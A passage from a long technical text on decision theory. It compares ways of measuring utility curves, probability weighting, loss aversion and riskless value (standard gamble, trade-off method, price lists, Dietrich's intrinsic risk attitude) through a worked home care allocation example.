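The last column uses a question that *Uncertainty Equivalents* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2010) proposed as a test of expected utility. The interviewer describes a lottery with an even chance of 36 or 100 hours, then finds what chance of 100 hours, with a remaining chance of none, the person considers equally good. Both options are lotteries, so a preference for certainty can't affect the answer. For someone who maximises expected utility and has u(36) = 0.5, the first lottery is worth 0.75, so the matching chance is 75%.

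Andreoni and Sprenger asked 76 students at the University of California, San Diego, questions of this kind. They varied the probabilities in the first lottery and checked whether the matching chance changed linearly with them, as expected utility requires. It did until the first lottery's chance of paying its lower amount reached 95%. From that point, expected utility failed for about 40% of the students, in a way that contradicted the usual weighting curve. About 38% violated stochastic dominance, valuing a sure amount above a lottery that would pay at least as much.

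The same students also stated certainty equivalents, which seemed to show the usual overweighting of small chances and underweighting of large ones. But this pattern came from the students who had violated stochastic dominance. If that is true in general, a correction based on γ = 0.61 may treat a preference for certainty as a distortion of probabilities. An interviewer would therefore do better to ask at least one question without a sure option before applying the correction.

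### The standard gamble

In a certainty-equivalent question the respondent adjusts an amount, but a health state may not come in amounts. Health economists therefore often use the standard gamble, in which the outcomes stay fixed and the probability changes. An interviewer might ask people to imagine that they will have severe arthritis for the rest of their lives unless they have an operation, which would restore them to full health if it succeeded and kill them if it failed. The interviewer then asks what chance of success would make the operation exactly as good as living with arthritis.

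If the answer is 85%, then severe arthritis has a utility of 0.85 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Health economists use such numbers to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. If each year counts equally, ten years with severe arthritis would count as 8.5 QALYs.

The method measures each health state's utility separately, so errors don't accumulate from one question to the next, but it requires people to understand probabilities well. Wakker and Deneffe also mention evidence that people pay more attention to whatever they state in their answer. Someone who has to name a probability may therefore worry more about the risk than someone who has to name an amount.

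Few people would accept any risk of death to cure a mild condition, so comparing the two directly makes a poor question. An interviewer can get around this with a chain of gambles, first comparing the mild condition with a more serious one and then comparing the serious one with death. For example, to find the utility of 36 hours of home care on a scale from none to 100 hours, the interviewer first finds the chance of 65 hours, with none otherwise, that is as good as 36 for sure, and then the chance of 100 hours, with none otherwise, that is as good as 65 for sure. Multiplying the two chances gives the utility of 36 hours.

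With curvature alone, the respondent answers 67% and then 75%, and the product is 0.50, which matches the answer to the direct question. With the milder curve and weighting, the respondent answers about 80% and 89%, so the product is 0.71, but the direct question still gives 0.50. Health economists have found that direct and chained standard gambles disagree in practice. In the home care example, replacing each answer with its weight removes the disagreement. The weights are about 0.61 and 0.69, and their product is 0.42, the same as the corrected answer to the direct question.

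### Lists of paired choices

Both methods so far require the respondent to identify a point of exact indifference, which can be difficult. In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury introduced a list of ten simple choices that became very popular with experimental economists. In each row, respondents choose between option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment is the same for both options and rises in steps of 10 percentage points, from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last.

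Option A has the higher average in the first four rows, so a risk-neutral person switches to B in the fifth. A more cautious person switches later. If someone who maximises expected utility switches in the sixth row, the exponent of their power curve is between 0.59 and 0.86. The home care respondent's exponent of 0.68 is in this range.

The list is quick and easy to use, but Drichoutis and Lusk argue that it reveals little about curvature. Under rank-dependent utility, a person chooses A when

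w(p) / [1 − w(p)] < [u(1.60) − u(0.10)] / [u(3.85) − u(2.00)]

Only the left side changes from row to row, so the ten rows contain many probabilities but only four amounts of money and at most two differences in utility. A person with a straight utility curve and a γ of 0.6 also switches in the sixth row, so an analyst who ignored probability weighting would wrongly report a concave curve.

Probability weighting can also make the list give different results from other methods. With an exponent of 0.85 and a γ of 0.61, the home care respondent would not switch until the seventh row. An analyst who assumed expected utility would then put the exponent between 0.32 and 0.59, well below the 0.68 from the coin flip over hours of care, even though the respondent had not changed between the two questions.

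Drichoutis and Lusk designed a second list in which every probability is 50% and the payments change from row to row. Its 22 different amounts provide more information about the utility curve, but under rank-dependent utility, the weight people give to a 50% chance still affects their answers. After testing both lists with 100 students at the University of Ioannina in Greece, they concluded that combining the two gave better predictions of choices.

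The length of a list also affects people's answers. In *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre gave students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona the full Holt and Laury list, with larger payments in euros, and versions with three rows missing. In the full list, students chose the safer option 71% of the time in the sixth row and 34% in the seventh. Without the last three rows, these figures fell to 58% and 18%, even though the options in both rows were the same. Reversing the order of the list did not remove the effect.

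Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found no significant effect when they repeated the test with a list of certainty equivalents, in which people choose between a coin flip for €15 or €5 and sure amounts that rise from €5 to €15. They could not explain why the two lists gave different results. For home care, a list that compares the coin flip with rising numbers of sure hours would therefore be a safer choice, although the answers would still need correcting for probability weighting.

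### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe proposed a method that needs no correction for probability weighting. In their trade-off method, the respondent compares two lotteries that use the same probabilities. The home care interviewer could begin with these options:

- Lottery A: an even chance of X hours or none.
- Lottery B: an even chance of 20 hours or 10.

The interviewer raises X until the respondent finds A and B equally good. Suppose this happens at 39 hours. The interviewer then replaces the 20 in lottery B with 39 and finds the new value of X, which might be 60. Repeating the step with 60 in lottery B might give 82.

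The respondent loses the same thing each time they choose A, because 10 hours turn into none if the coin lands the wrong way. Each increase in the better outcome must therefore make up for the same loss. If the better outcome has weight s, the first two answers imply that

s × [u(39) − u(20)] = (1 − s) × [u(10) − u(0)]

s × [u(60) − u(39)] = (1 − s) × [u(10) − u(0)]

The right sides are identical, so the left sides must be equal as well. Dividing by s leaves

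u(60) − u(39) = u(39) − u(20)

The analyst can now tell, without knowing s, that going from 20 to 39 hours adds as much utility as going from 39 to 60. This works whether the respondent gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.50, 0.42 or 0.30, as long as the weight is the same in every question. Under rank-dependent utility, the weight stays the same because every value of X, starting at 20 hours, is larger than the fixed amounts of 10 and 0 hours, so X is always the better outcome.

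The size of the steps shows how the curve bends, since a straight curve would make them all equal. A respondent with an exponent of 0.85 and a γ of 0.61 would give the answers of 39, 60 and 82, with steps that grow only slightly, from 19 hours to 22. A respondent with an exponent of 0.68 and no weighting would answer 41, 66 and 95, with steps that grow from 21 hours to 29.

The interviewer does not need to state a probability. The outcomes could depend on whether an operation succeeds, or the interviewer could say that one outcome will "probably" happen. Different people may understand "probably" differently, but each person only has to interpret it consistently.

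The method's main drawbacks are that its questions are harder and its errors build up. Respondents have to compare four outcomes at a time, and each answer becomes part of the next question. If the errors are independent and of similar size, Wakker and Deneffe expect the error in the ninth value to be three times as large as in the first. An interviewer can check the sequence by repeating it with different fixed amounts. Respondents can also add the same number each time as a shortcut, as 16 participants did in the two experiments. This produces a straight curve whatever their actual preferences are.

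If the payments are real, respondents may also gain by exaggerating. Qiu and Steiger (2009), in *Understanding the Two Components of Risk Attitudes*, point out that someone who pretends to be very cautious will raise X and so be offered larger prizes in later questions.

### Comparing methods on the same people

Wakker and Deneffe tested the trade-off method against certainty equivalents and standard gambles. In the first experiment, 54 students and medical residents imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation before knowing which disease it was. How long they would live depended on both the disease and the operation. The researchers analysed the answers of 41 people, after excluding those who made clear mistakes, left questions blank or could find no lifespan long enough to match the last lottery.

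Starting from 6 years, the average trade-off answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps between answers grew, so later years seemed to add less utility. Each participant then gave certainty equivalents for coin flips based on their own answers. If people maximised expected utility, these certainty equivalents would have matched the first three trade-off answers, but they averaged only 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years, which implied a more sharply bent utility curve.

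The standard gamble gave a still more extreme result. Twenty participants considered a gamble that would give them either their longest lifespan or 6 years. For each of the three lifespans in between, they stated what chance of the longest lifespan would make the gamble as good as having that lifespan for certain. The trade-off answers implied chances of 25%, 50% and 75%, but the average responses were about 54%, 70% and 88%.

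In the second experiment, 36 people gave usable answers about investments. Certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from trade-off answers this time, but the standard gamble again implied more curvature, with average chances of about 36%, 56% and 79%. The trade-off method produced similar curves for money and for years of life, although participants were more cautious about years of life under the other methods. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that this extra caution came from departures from expected utility. If home care is more like years of life than money in this respect, an uncorrected coin-flip question could seriously exaggerate how quickly extra hours lose their value.

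One limitation of the experiments is that all the choices were hypothetical. The trade-off questions also always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. The small samples make it hard to be sure that the curves for money and life really were alike.

Qiu and Steiger used real payments to measure utility curvature and probability weighting separately in 124 students at Jena. They first found a series of amounts separated by equal steps in utility. For each amount between the smallest and largest, students then stated what chance of winning the largest, and otherwise receiving the smallest, would be as good as getting that amount for certain. Because Qiu and Steiger already knew the utilities, they could calculate the probability weights from these answers. Classified by power exponent, 68 students had concave utility curves, 27 had roughly straight ones and 29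 had convex ones. The curvature of a student's utility did not correlate with how strongly they distorted probabilities, so neither measure could substitute for the other.

Surprisingly, only 19 students overweighted small chances and underweighted large ones, while 81 underweighted both. The formula that Qiu and Steiger fitted to the median answers gives a 50% chance a weight of only 0.30. If the home care respondent were like that median student, u(36) would be 0.30 and the exponent would be 1.17. The curve would then be convex, and a system that added up utilities would have a reason to concentrate hours on fewer people. The students played for small sums and reversed about 30% of their repeated choices, although these were between nearly equal options. Even so, the result makes it risky to correct one person's answer with another person's weighting curve.

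In *Context matters*, Zhou and Hey (2017) tested whether the choice of method matters more than the choice of theory. They gave 96 people 48 price lists, 80 choices between pairs of lotteries, 54 questions about the value of a lottery and 81 questions about how to divide money between possible events. Most earlier comparisons used only one question per method, so an apparent disagreement between methods could have come from a single careless answer.

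They then estimated each person's risk aversion under both expected utility and rank-dependent utility, using two different formulas for the utility curve. The estimates depended more on the method than on the theory or formula, so correcting for probability weighting doesn't remove all the disagreement between methods. People may be partly working out their preferences as they answer, in which case no correction could recover a single curve that existed beforehand. A designer can at least use more than one method and check whether the choice of method would change the system's decisions.

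### Loss aversion and the gap between methods

Probability weighting alone cannot explain why standard gambles suggest more caution than certainty equivalents. Under rank-dependent utility, both methods give the same equation for 36 hours, u(36) = w(p). A respondent who finds 36 hours as good as an even chance of 100 hours or none should therefore answer 50% when the interviewer fixes the 36 hours and varies the chance.

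Prospect theory offers another explanation. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss matters more to them than an equal gain (loss aversion). In a standard gamble, the sure 36 hours stay the same, so the respondent may come to think of them as already theirs and see the lottery as a chance to gain 64 hours or lose 36. In a certainty-equivalent question, the sure amount keeps changing, so the respondent may instead start from zero and see every outcome as a gain.

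Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed correcting both methods with prospect theory's estimates of loss aversion and probability weighting. A simplified version shows how this works for the standard gamble. Let λ be the number of times more that losses count than gains, and use the same weighting function for both. When the gamble is exactly as good as keeping 36 hours, the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

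w(p) × [u(100) − u(36)] = λ × w(1 − p) × [u(36) − u(0)]

With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, this gives

u(36) = w(p) / [w(p) + λ × w(1 − p)]

Suppose that λ is 2 and the respondent's true u(36) is 0.42. In the standard gamble, they will ask for about a 65% chance of 100 hours. An analyst who assumes expected utility will therefore report a u(36) of 0.65 from the standard gamble, but 0.50 from the certainty-equivalent question. Correcting only for probability weighting lowers the standard-gamble figure to 0.50 and the certainty-equivalent figure to 0.42. Correcting the standard gamble for loss aversion as well lowers its figure to 0.42, so the two methods agree.

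In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that their correction removed the discrepancies between the two methods. This is good evidence for the correction, but both methods could still produce the same wrong curve, so analysts also compare corrected curves with riskless value. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the corrected utilities when an interviewer cannot go back over the inconsistencies with the respondent.

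The correction also relies on a guess about the reference point. If the respondent already thought of the sure 36 hours as theirs in the original question, a λ of only about 1.8 could explain the answer with a straight curve and no probability weighting, because losing 36 hours would feel as bad as gaining 64 would feel good. The interviewer could try to control the reference point by stating that the respondent has no hours yet and will receive whatever the chosen option provides.

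In health economics, a standard gamble often gives a different value for a health state from a time trade-off, which measures how many years of life people would give up for better health. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) tried to reduce the difference by correcting for loss aversion and probability weighting. They also allowed for the fact that later years of life may add less utility than earlier ones, which affects the time trade-off even though it involves no lottery.

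### Rabin's theorem as a warning sign

An analyst who leaves out loss aversion and probability weighting has to attribute all of a person's caution to the curvature of their utility function. Rabin's example of someone who, at every level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 shows why this fails for small bets.

The argument is easier to follow if wealth is divided into $110 blocks. Refusing the bet means that the next $110 would add less utility than the last $100 did. On a concave curve, the last $100 added at most 10/11 as much utility as the last $110. Each block therefore adds less than 10/11 as much utility as the block below it.

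Let the block just below the person's current wealth be worth 1. All the blocks above it together are worth no more than

10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + … = 10

No prize, however large, can add more than 10. Going down, each block is worth at least 1.1 times the one above it, so losing eight blocks costs at least

1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷ = 11.4

Eight blocks come to $880. The person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $880 or winning any sum at all.

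An analyst can run the same check on a respondent. Suppose someone with 50 hours of home care refuses an even chance of losing 1 hour or gaining 1.1. A power curve fits this refusal only if its exponent is about −3.5 or lower, with a minus sign in front of the formula so that more hours still count as better. But someone with that curve would also refuse an even chance of losing 10 hours or gaining any number of hours. An analyst who gets such an exponent from small bets should suspect the model before concluding that extra hours are nearly worthless to the respondent.

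Both other explanations avoid the absurd result. If losses count twice as much as gains, a person with an otherwise straight curve will refuse to risk $100 for $110, but will risk $880 for anything over $1,760. If the person instead gives a 50% chance of winning a weight of 0.42, they will also refuse the small bet, but will risk $880 for anything over about $1,212.

Some researchers claim that loss aversion disappears when the stakes are small, and so doubt that it can explain why people refuse small bets. Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023) argue in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size* that these researchers define loss aversion by people's choices, which may also reflect probability weighting and declining sensitivity to larger gains and losses.

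## Separating how much people value an outcome from how they feel about risk

Correcting for probability weighting raised the exponent of the home care respondent's curve from 0.68 to 0.85, but the corrected curve still bends. Each extra hour of care may do the respondent less good than the one before, or the respondent may dislike risk about how much good the care does. An interviewer can't easily separate these explanations using lottery questions, but can also ask questions that involve no risk and compare the answers with the curve from the lotteries.

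### Questions without lotteries

Riskless value, written v, measures how much better one outcome is than another for a person. The most direct way to find it is to ask which of two improvements is larger, for example going from 10 hours of home care to 20 or going from 60 to 75. In 1936 Franz Alt showed that sufficiently consistent judgments of this kind determine a numerical scale on which

v(b) − v(a) > v(d) − v(c)

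exactly when the person judges the step from a to b to be larger than the step from c to d. As with vNM utility, the zero point and unit are arbitrary.

The method assumes that people can judge the size of an improvement and that their judgments stay consistent when improvements are added together. If going from 0 to 20 hours is as large an improvement as going from 45 to 72, and 20 to 45 is as large as 72 to 100, then 0 to 45 must be as large as 45 to 100.

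Midpoint questions are a quicker way to get a curve. The interviewer names two amounts and asks which amount lies halfway between them in value. Suppose the respondent says that going from 0 to 45 hours is as large an improvement as going from 45 to 100. With v(0) = 0 and v(100) = 1, v(45) must be 0.5, and the power form gives an exponent of ln 0.5 / ln 0.45, or about 0.87. On that curve, the next midpoints would be about 20 and 72 hours. The interviewer can check them by asking for the midpoint between 20 and 72, which should again be 45. Respondents may mistakenly give the midpoint in hours instead of in value. Someone who does this will say 50, and their curve will look straight whatever the hours are worth to them.

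In a rating task, the respondent marks each outcome on a line from the worst outcome to the best. A respondent who marks 36 hours 41% of the way along has a v(36) of 0.41, which the exponent of 0.87 also implies. Ratings are fast, but they assume that equal distances on the line stand for equal improvements. People may avoid the ends of the line or spread their marks evenly along it, which would make the rating of 36 hours depend on the other amounts listed.

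In a time trade-off, the respondent states a preference between two certain prospects and doesn't have to judge the size of a difference. Suppose the respondent finds ten years with no home care as good as five years with 100 hours a month, and ten years with 36 hours a month as good as seven years with 100. If ten years with 100 hours are worth 10, then ten years with no care are worth 5 and ten years with 36 hours are worth 7. Moving from none to 36 hours therefore provides two fifths of the gain from moving from none to 100, so v(36) is 0.40. This calculation assumes that every year counts equally and that an hour of care is worth the same in a short life as in a long one. A reluctance to give up years of life would also distort the answers.

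### Utility as a function of value

Dyer and Sarin (1982), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, separated risk attitude from strength of preference by comparing a person's vNM utility curve with their riskless value curve. David Bell and Howard Raiffa developed the same idea in 1988. The relationship is

u(x) = h(v(x))

The function v converts hours into value, and h converts that value into u, the utility that explains choices between lotteries. The curvature of h is the person's intrinsic risk attitude. If h is straight, the person is neutral to risk in value, and u and v are the same curve apart from their zero point and unit. If h is concave, the person will accept a sure outcome worth less than the gamble's average value. If h is convex, the person will want more than the average value before giving up the gamble. A person can have a concave v and a convex h, so someone who values each extra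 hour less than the last may still enjoy taking risks with value.

For the respondent, v(x) is x^0.87 when x is a fraction of 100 hours. The uncorrected utility curve is x^0.68, so

h(v) = v^(0.68/0.87), or about v^0.78

This looks like clear intrinsic risk aversion. Someone with the same v who was neutral to risk in value would find a coin flip between 100 hours and none as good as 45 hours for sure, because both have an average value of 0.5. The respondent answered 36 hours, 14 less than the average payoff of 50. Diminishing value accounts for 5 of those 14 hours, and caution about value seems to account for the other 9.

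The corrected curve gives a very different result. Its exponent is 0.85, so h(v) is about v^0.98, which is almost straight. If the respondent gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42, the coin flip has a weighted value of 0.42, the same as the value of about 37 hours. Probability weighting then accounts for 8 of the 14 hours, leaving only 1 for intrinsic risk aversion.

A system that shares out care according to v would treat an extra hour as worth about 1.2 times as much to someone with 10 hours as to someone with 50. With the uncorrected utility curve, the ratio was about 1.7.

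The remaining hour is too small to support a conclusion. If the respondent had given a midpoint of 42 hours instead of 45, v would have an exponent of 0.80 and h(v) would be about v^1.06, which is slightly risk-seeking. A midpoint of 48 would make h(v) about v^0.90, which is risk-averse. The weighting parameter γ matters just as much. With the midpoint at 45, raising γ from 0.56 to 0.71, the range of typical estimates, lowers the exponent of h from 1.05 to 0.88. One midpoint and one certainty equivalent therefore cannot establish whether the respondent likes or dislikes risk in value.

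Sarin (1982), in *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, asked when a utility curve can legitimately represent strength of preference. The main condition is that if two changes would be equally large improvements whatever happens, a person must also consider them equally large before knowing what will happen.

A coin flip shows how much this requires. Suppose a respondent receives hours only if the coin lands heads, and considers an increase from 0 to 45 hours as large an improvement as one from 45 to 100. The two increases are equally valuable if the coin lands heads, and neither makes any difference if it lands tails. They must therefore be equally valuable before the toss, so an even chance of 100 hours is worth twice as much as an even chance of 45.

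Sarin also assumes that an improvement in one state of the world matters equally whatever the person would get in another. Adding 45 hours on heads, when the person would otherwise get nothing, is therefore as great an improvement as then adding 45 hours on tails. The two improvements together give a sure 45 hours, so a sure 45 hours must also be worth twice as much as an even chance of 45 hours or none. The respondent should then find a sure 45 hours as good as an even chance of 100 or none.

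A cautious respondent could reasonably reject the second assumption. Adding 45 hours of care on tails removes the risk of ending up with none if heads already gives 45 hours, but not if heads gives nothing. The addition therefore matters more in the first case to someone who wants a guaranteed minimum.

### Comparing the two curves in experiments

Early research seemed to show that people's utility curves usually differ from their riskless value curves. Krzysztofowicz (1983) addressed the distinction in *Strength of preference and risk attitude in utility measurement*, soon after Dyer and Sarin. Another early study compared 29 pairs of curves. Utility matched riskless value in only three pairs, and only ten showed aversion to risk in value.

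These comparisons are hard to interpret because the early studies assumed expected utility when they drew the risky curve. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, point out that different lottery methods disagreed with each other about as much as they did with riskless methods. A gap between u and v could therefore come from the lottery questions. By 1989 several researchers, including Krzysztofowicz and a co-author, had suggested giving up the expected-utility approach to the problem.

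In the largest of these comparisons, *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* (Smidts, 1997) measured 253 farmers' attitudes to price risk and their strength of preference in two consecutive years. An exponential relationship between u and v fit the data clearly better than a straight line. Farmers differed a great deal, and most were intrinsically risk-seeking. Their attitudes did not change significantly on average, but the two years' measurements correlated only weakly, so a designer who measured one person's h could not count on finding a similar h a year later.

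Probability weighting may explain part of the difference between the farmers' two curves, but it doesn't easily explain why most were risk-seeking. Correcting for an underweighted 50% chance makes people look less cautious, so it would make h even more convex. Farmers who sell at uncertain prices every year may be more comfortable with that kind of risk than other people.

Stalmeier and Bezembinder (1999), in *The Discrepancy between Risky and Riskless Utilities*, used prospect theory to explain why the two kinds of utility differ. Health researchers had usually attributed the difference to attitudes to risk, which they said only risky utilities include. The study compared certainty equivalents with judgments of strength of preference for different amounts of time with migraine. The two methods gave similar results once the analysis allowed for probability weighting.

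Abdellaoui and colleagues ran a similar test with money. They interviewed 50 economics students in Cachan, near Paris, and excluded three who seemed not to understand the instructions. The other 47 first answered trade-off questions, which measure equal steps in utility whatever weight a person gives to the probabilities. They then answered questions that involved no lotteries. Each student named an amount that they preferred to their first trade-off answer as strongly as they preferred that answer to 5,000 French francs. They then named larger and larger amounts, keeping the strength of preference the same at each step.

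| Step above 5,000 francs | Average trade-off answer | Average riskless answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (taken from the trade-off answer) |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.12 to 0.21. Both series departed significantly from a straight line.

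To check the trade-off answers, the researchers asked 34 of the students for certainty equivalents. People typically weight a one-third chance correctly, and when the lottery gave a one-third chance of the top amount, the resulting curve agreed with the other two. When the lottery gave a two-thirds chance of the top amount and otherwise 5,000 francs, the average certainty equivalent was 13,329 francs. Expected utility assigns this amount a utility of two thirds, but the trade-off answers reached that level only at about 18,000 francs. People typically give a two-thirds chance a weight of only 0.51. Using that weight lowers the utility of 13,329 francs to 0.51, close to the trade-off answers, which reached 0.50 at 14,244 francs. After this correction, the researchers found no significant differences among the curves.

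This is good evidence that probability weighting can make people look intrinsically risk-averse, but weaker evidence that intrinsic risk attitudes don't exist. A sample of 47 may be too small to detect a modest difference, and every riskless average that could differ from the matching trade-off answer was higher, by 12% at the last step. Each answer builds on the one before, so one early difference could have carried through to the rest. But if the gap is real, riskless value flattens faster than utility, and the students were slightly risk-seeking about value, like most of the farmers. The amounts were also hypothetical. Tests on individual students gave no significant results, so the curves agree for group averages, but a particular person's curves may still differ.

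Later comparisons of health states also support the correction. Ratings were lower than standard-gamble utilities, with an effect size of 0.23. Correcting the gambles for loss aversion, framing and probability weighting reduced the difference to 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.05). Ratings and time trade-offs did not differ significantly even without a correction. Again, the correction applied to average utilities, not individual ones.

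Wakker (1994) had already proposed an analysis that fits most of these results. Questions like those in the trade-off method isolate differences in utility, and the analyst can then attribute the rest of a person's caution to how they weight probabilities. On this account, utility already measures value, so h is unnecessary. The main evidence against it here is that the farmers' curves differed in a direction that the usual pattern of probability weighting would not produce.

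### Dietrich's four explanations of one curve

The philosopher and economist Franz Dietrich defends the view that utility combines value with an intrinsic risk attitude. In *Welfare vs. Utility* (2026), he tries to recover value without asking anyone to compare improvements. He starts with four explanations of the same concave utility curve. The table applies them to the home care respondent's uncorrected curve. The exponents in the last row are one example of many that would fit.

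| Explanation | Riskless value v | Utility of value h | Midpoint in value between 0 and 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour adds the same value, and the person is averse to risk in value | x | v^0.68 | 50 hours |
| Later hours add less value, and the person is neutral to risk in value | x^0.68 | v | 36 hours |
| Later hours add slightly less value, and the person is slightly averse | x^0.87 | v^0.78 | 45 hours |
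| Later hours add more value, and the person is strongly averse | x^1.2 | v^0.57 | 56 hours |

For someone who maximises expected utility, all four explanations predict the same choices between lotteries, but they have different consequences for sharing out care. If the fourth explanation is true, a system that maximised total value would concentrate the hours on a few people, even though the respondent's own lottery choices are cautious.

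Dietrich also shows how the two influences combine at each point on the curve. If one prime marks a curve's slope and two primes mark the rate at which the slope changes, then

u″/u′ = v″/v′ + v′ × h″/h′

The left side is the standard measure of how fast utility flattens. The first term on the right is the part due to diminishing value, and the second is the part due to the intrinsic risk attitude. That attitude has a larger effect where an extra hour adds more value, because a gamble over the same number of hours puts more value at risk. For power curves, the equation reduces to a sum that is the same at every number of hours. The respondent's uncorrected curve has a bend of 0.32, which is 1 minus its exponent. Diminishing value contributes 0.13 and the apparent risk attitude contributes 0.19. On the corrected curve, the total is 0.15, and the risk attitude contributes 0.02.

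To narrow down the possibilities, Dietrich assumes that a person's intrinsic risk attitude is constant. This means that if every result of a gamble improves by the same amount of value, the sure value that the person finds equally good must rise by that amount too. For instance, someone who finds an even chance of 1 or 2 units of value as good as a sure 1.4 must find an even chance of 2 or 3 as good as a sure 2.4.

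The same assumption about money would be implausible. Someone who finds an even chance of owning $0 or $10,000 as good as owning $2,000 would have to find an even chance of owning $100,000 or $110,000 as good as owning $102,000. But the difference between $100,000 and $110,000 hardly affects how well off a person is, so there is little reason to give up an average of $3,000 to avoid the risk. Stating the assumption in units of value avoids this problem.

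Dietrich's main argument for a constant attitude is that caution about gains and losses in value may be a deep personality trait that doesn't depend on how well off someone is. The exponential relationship in Smidts's data on farmers fits a constant attitude. But a person could instead be most cautious when a gamble might leave them without a decent minimum, and less cautious above it. The power form of h used for the respondent behaves this way. For an even chance of 0 or 45 hours, it predicts a certainty equivalent of about 16 hours, while a constant attitude that also fits the midpoint predicts about 18. For an even chance of 45 or 100 hours, the predictions are 71 and 70. Most respondents' answers are probably too imprecise for an interviewer to tell the two forms apart.

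### The parameter that lotteries leave open

Dietrich proves that, for smooth curves, a constant intrinsic risk attitude holds exactly when

v = ln(ρu + 1) / ρ

for some choice of the zero point and unit of u. The number ρ is the intrinsic risk attitude. It is negative for someone averse to risk in value and positive for a risk seeker. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes v = u, which is the assumption Daniel Bernoulli made in 1738 and Harsanyi relied on. Solving for utility gives

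u = (e^(ρv) − 1) / ρ

so a constant attitude makes h exponential.

On scales where both u and v run from 0 for no hours to 1 for 100 hours, this becomes

u = (e^(kv) − 1) / (e^k − 1)

where k has the same sign as ρ. The respondent's uncorrected lottery curve fits any value of k. If k is −1.02, the midpoint in value is 50 hours. If k is −0.66, it is 45. If k is 0, it is 36, and if k is 0.5, it is about 30. No further lottery over these hours could reveal which is right, because v changes along with k and leaves u exactly as it was. The answer to one midpoint question would settle it. A midpoint of 45 makes k equal to −0.66 on the uncorrected curve and brings it close to 0 on the corrected one.

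Dietrich avoids the need for that question by assuming that value has no upper or lower limit, so situations can be arbitrarily good or bad. If a person's utility has an upper limit, the function h must flatten towards it, and under a constant attitude the position of the limit determines ρ. If utility has a lower limit but no upper limit, the person is a risk seeker. If utility has no limit in either direction, ρ is 0. Only the zero point and unit of value then remain arbitrary, and Dietrich fixes these by choosing a reference situation, such as a poverty line.

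Under the range assumption, if a power curve covers every positive amount of a good, riskless value is logarithmic whatever the exponent. An economist who applied this to income could therefore work out, without knowing how cautious people are, how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises.

This result conflicts with the respondent's own judgment about home care. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 hour to 10 is as large an improvement as going from 10 to 100, but on the curve from the midpoint answer, the second improvement is about seven times as large. The logarithmic result would also imply that the respondent seeks risk in value, even though they gave up 9 hours more than diminishing value could explain on the uncorrected curve.

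The conflict arises because a logarithm falls without limit as the hours approach zero, so having almost no care would have to be infinitely bad. Dietrich allows the range to include purely theoretical situations, and a fuller description of people's lives might include much worse outcomes than a lack of home care. But an interviewer who asks only about 0 to 100 hours has no evidence about those outcomes. Dietrich also considers other ranges and other forms of constant risk attitude, which lead to different measures of value from the same lottery choices. For home care, asking directly about improvements seems a better basis for choosing ρ than an assumption about infinitely bad outcomes.

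### The objection that riskless comparisons are artefacts

Many economists would object to the direct question. A person can choose 45 hours over none and 100 hours over 45, but nobody chooses between the improvement from 0 to 45 and the improvement from 45 to 100. Since the 1930s, most economists have regarded judgments about the size of improvements as meaningless because they rest on introspection. Dietrich also avoids them, allowing only a ranking of options as evidence, because a ranking of differences goes beyond what choices reveal.

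Choices do reveal some of those differences. If a person always prefers more hours to fewer, going from 10 to 40 must be a larger improvement than going from 20 to 30, because it includes the smaller one. But this reasoning can't rank steps that don't overlap, such as 0 to 45 and 45 to 100. Harsanyi's comparison of coin flips can rank them, but only by utility, so any intrinsic risk attitude affects the result.

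Riskless answers also seem to depend on the question. In *Preference Reversals* (Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1997), many participants preferred living 10 years with a migraine on five days a week to living 20 years with the same migraines. Yet when they stated how many years in good health would be as good as each option, they usually gave a higher number for the 20 years. A researcher would conclude from the choice that the extra ten years were bad for these people, but from their time trade-off answers that they were good. Neither question involved risk, so removing the lottery is not enough to remove the bias.

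A similar problem could explain why trade-off answers agree with judgments of strength of preference. Both tasks ask for a series of rising amounts, and people may use the same shortcut in each. Abdellaoui and colleagues used certainty equivalents partly to test this possibility. Those questions have a different format, so a shortcut would probably have produced a different curve, but the curves agreed. The researchers also offer a less worrying explanation. Each rise in a trade-off question has to make up for the same loss, so people may already be judging strength of preference when they answer. The two methods would then agree because they measure the same thing.

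Relying only on choices would not solve the problem either. Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that people's choices can reverse when the question changes in ways that should not matter, and the standard gamble and certainty equivalents give different results even though both use lotteries. Abdellaoui and colleagues propose using introspective answers where researchers can firmly connect them with observed choices. This is sensible, but it makes riskless questions most trustworthy where their answers already agree with people's choices. When the two disagree, as they did for the farmers, the proposal gives a designer no way to decide which to believe.

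An interviewer can at least check whether the midpoint stays near 45 hours when the question is asked in different ways. The interviewer could ask what the first 45 hours would provide and what the next 55 would add, then ask again which improvement is larger, or could obtain the same value from a rating or a time trade-off. If the answers put the midpoint between 42 and 48 hours, the exponent of v lies between about 0.80 and 0.94. An extra hour is then worth between 1.4 and 1.1 times as much to someone with 10 hours as to someone with 50, and the designer can work out how the system would divide the care at both ends of that range.

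## Asking people to judge for others instead of for themselves

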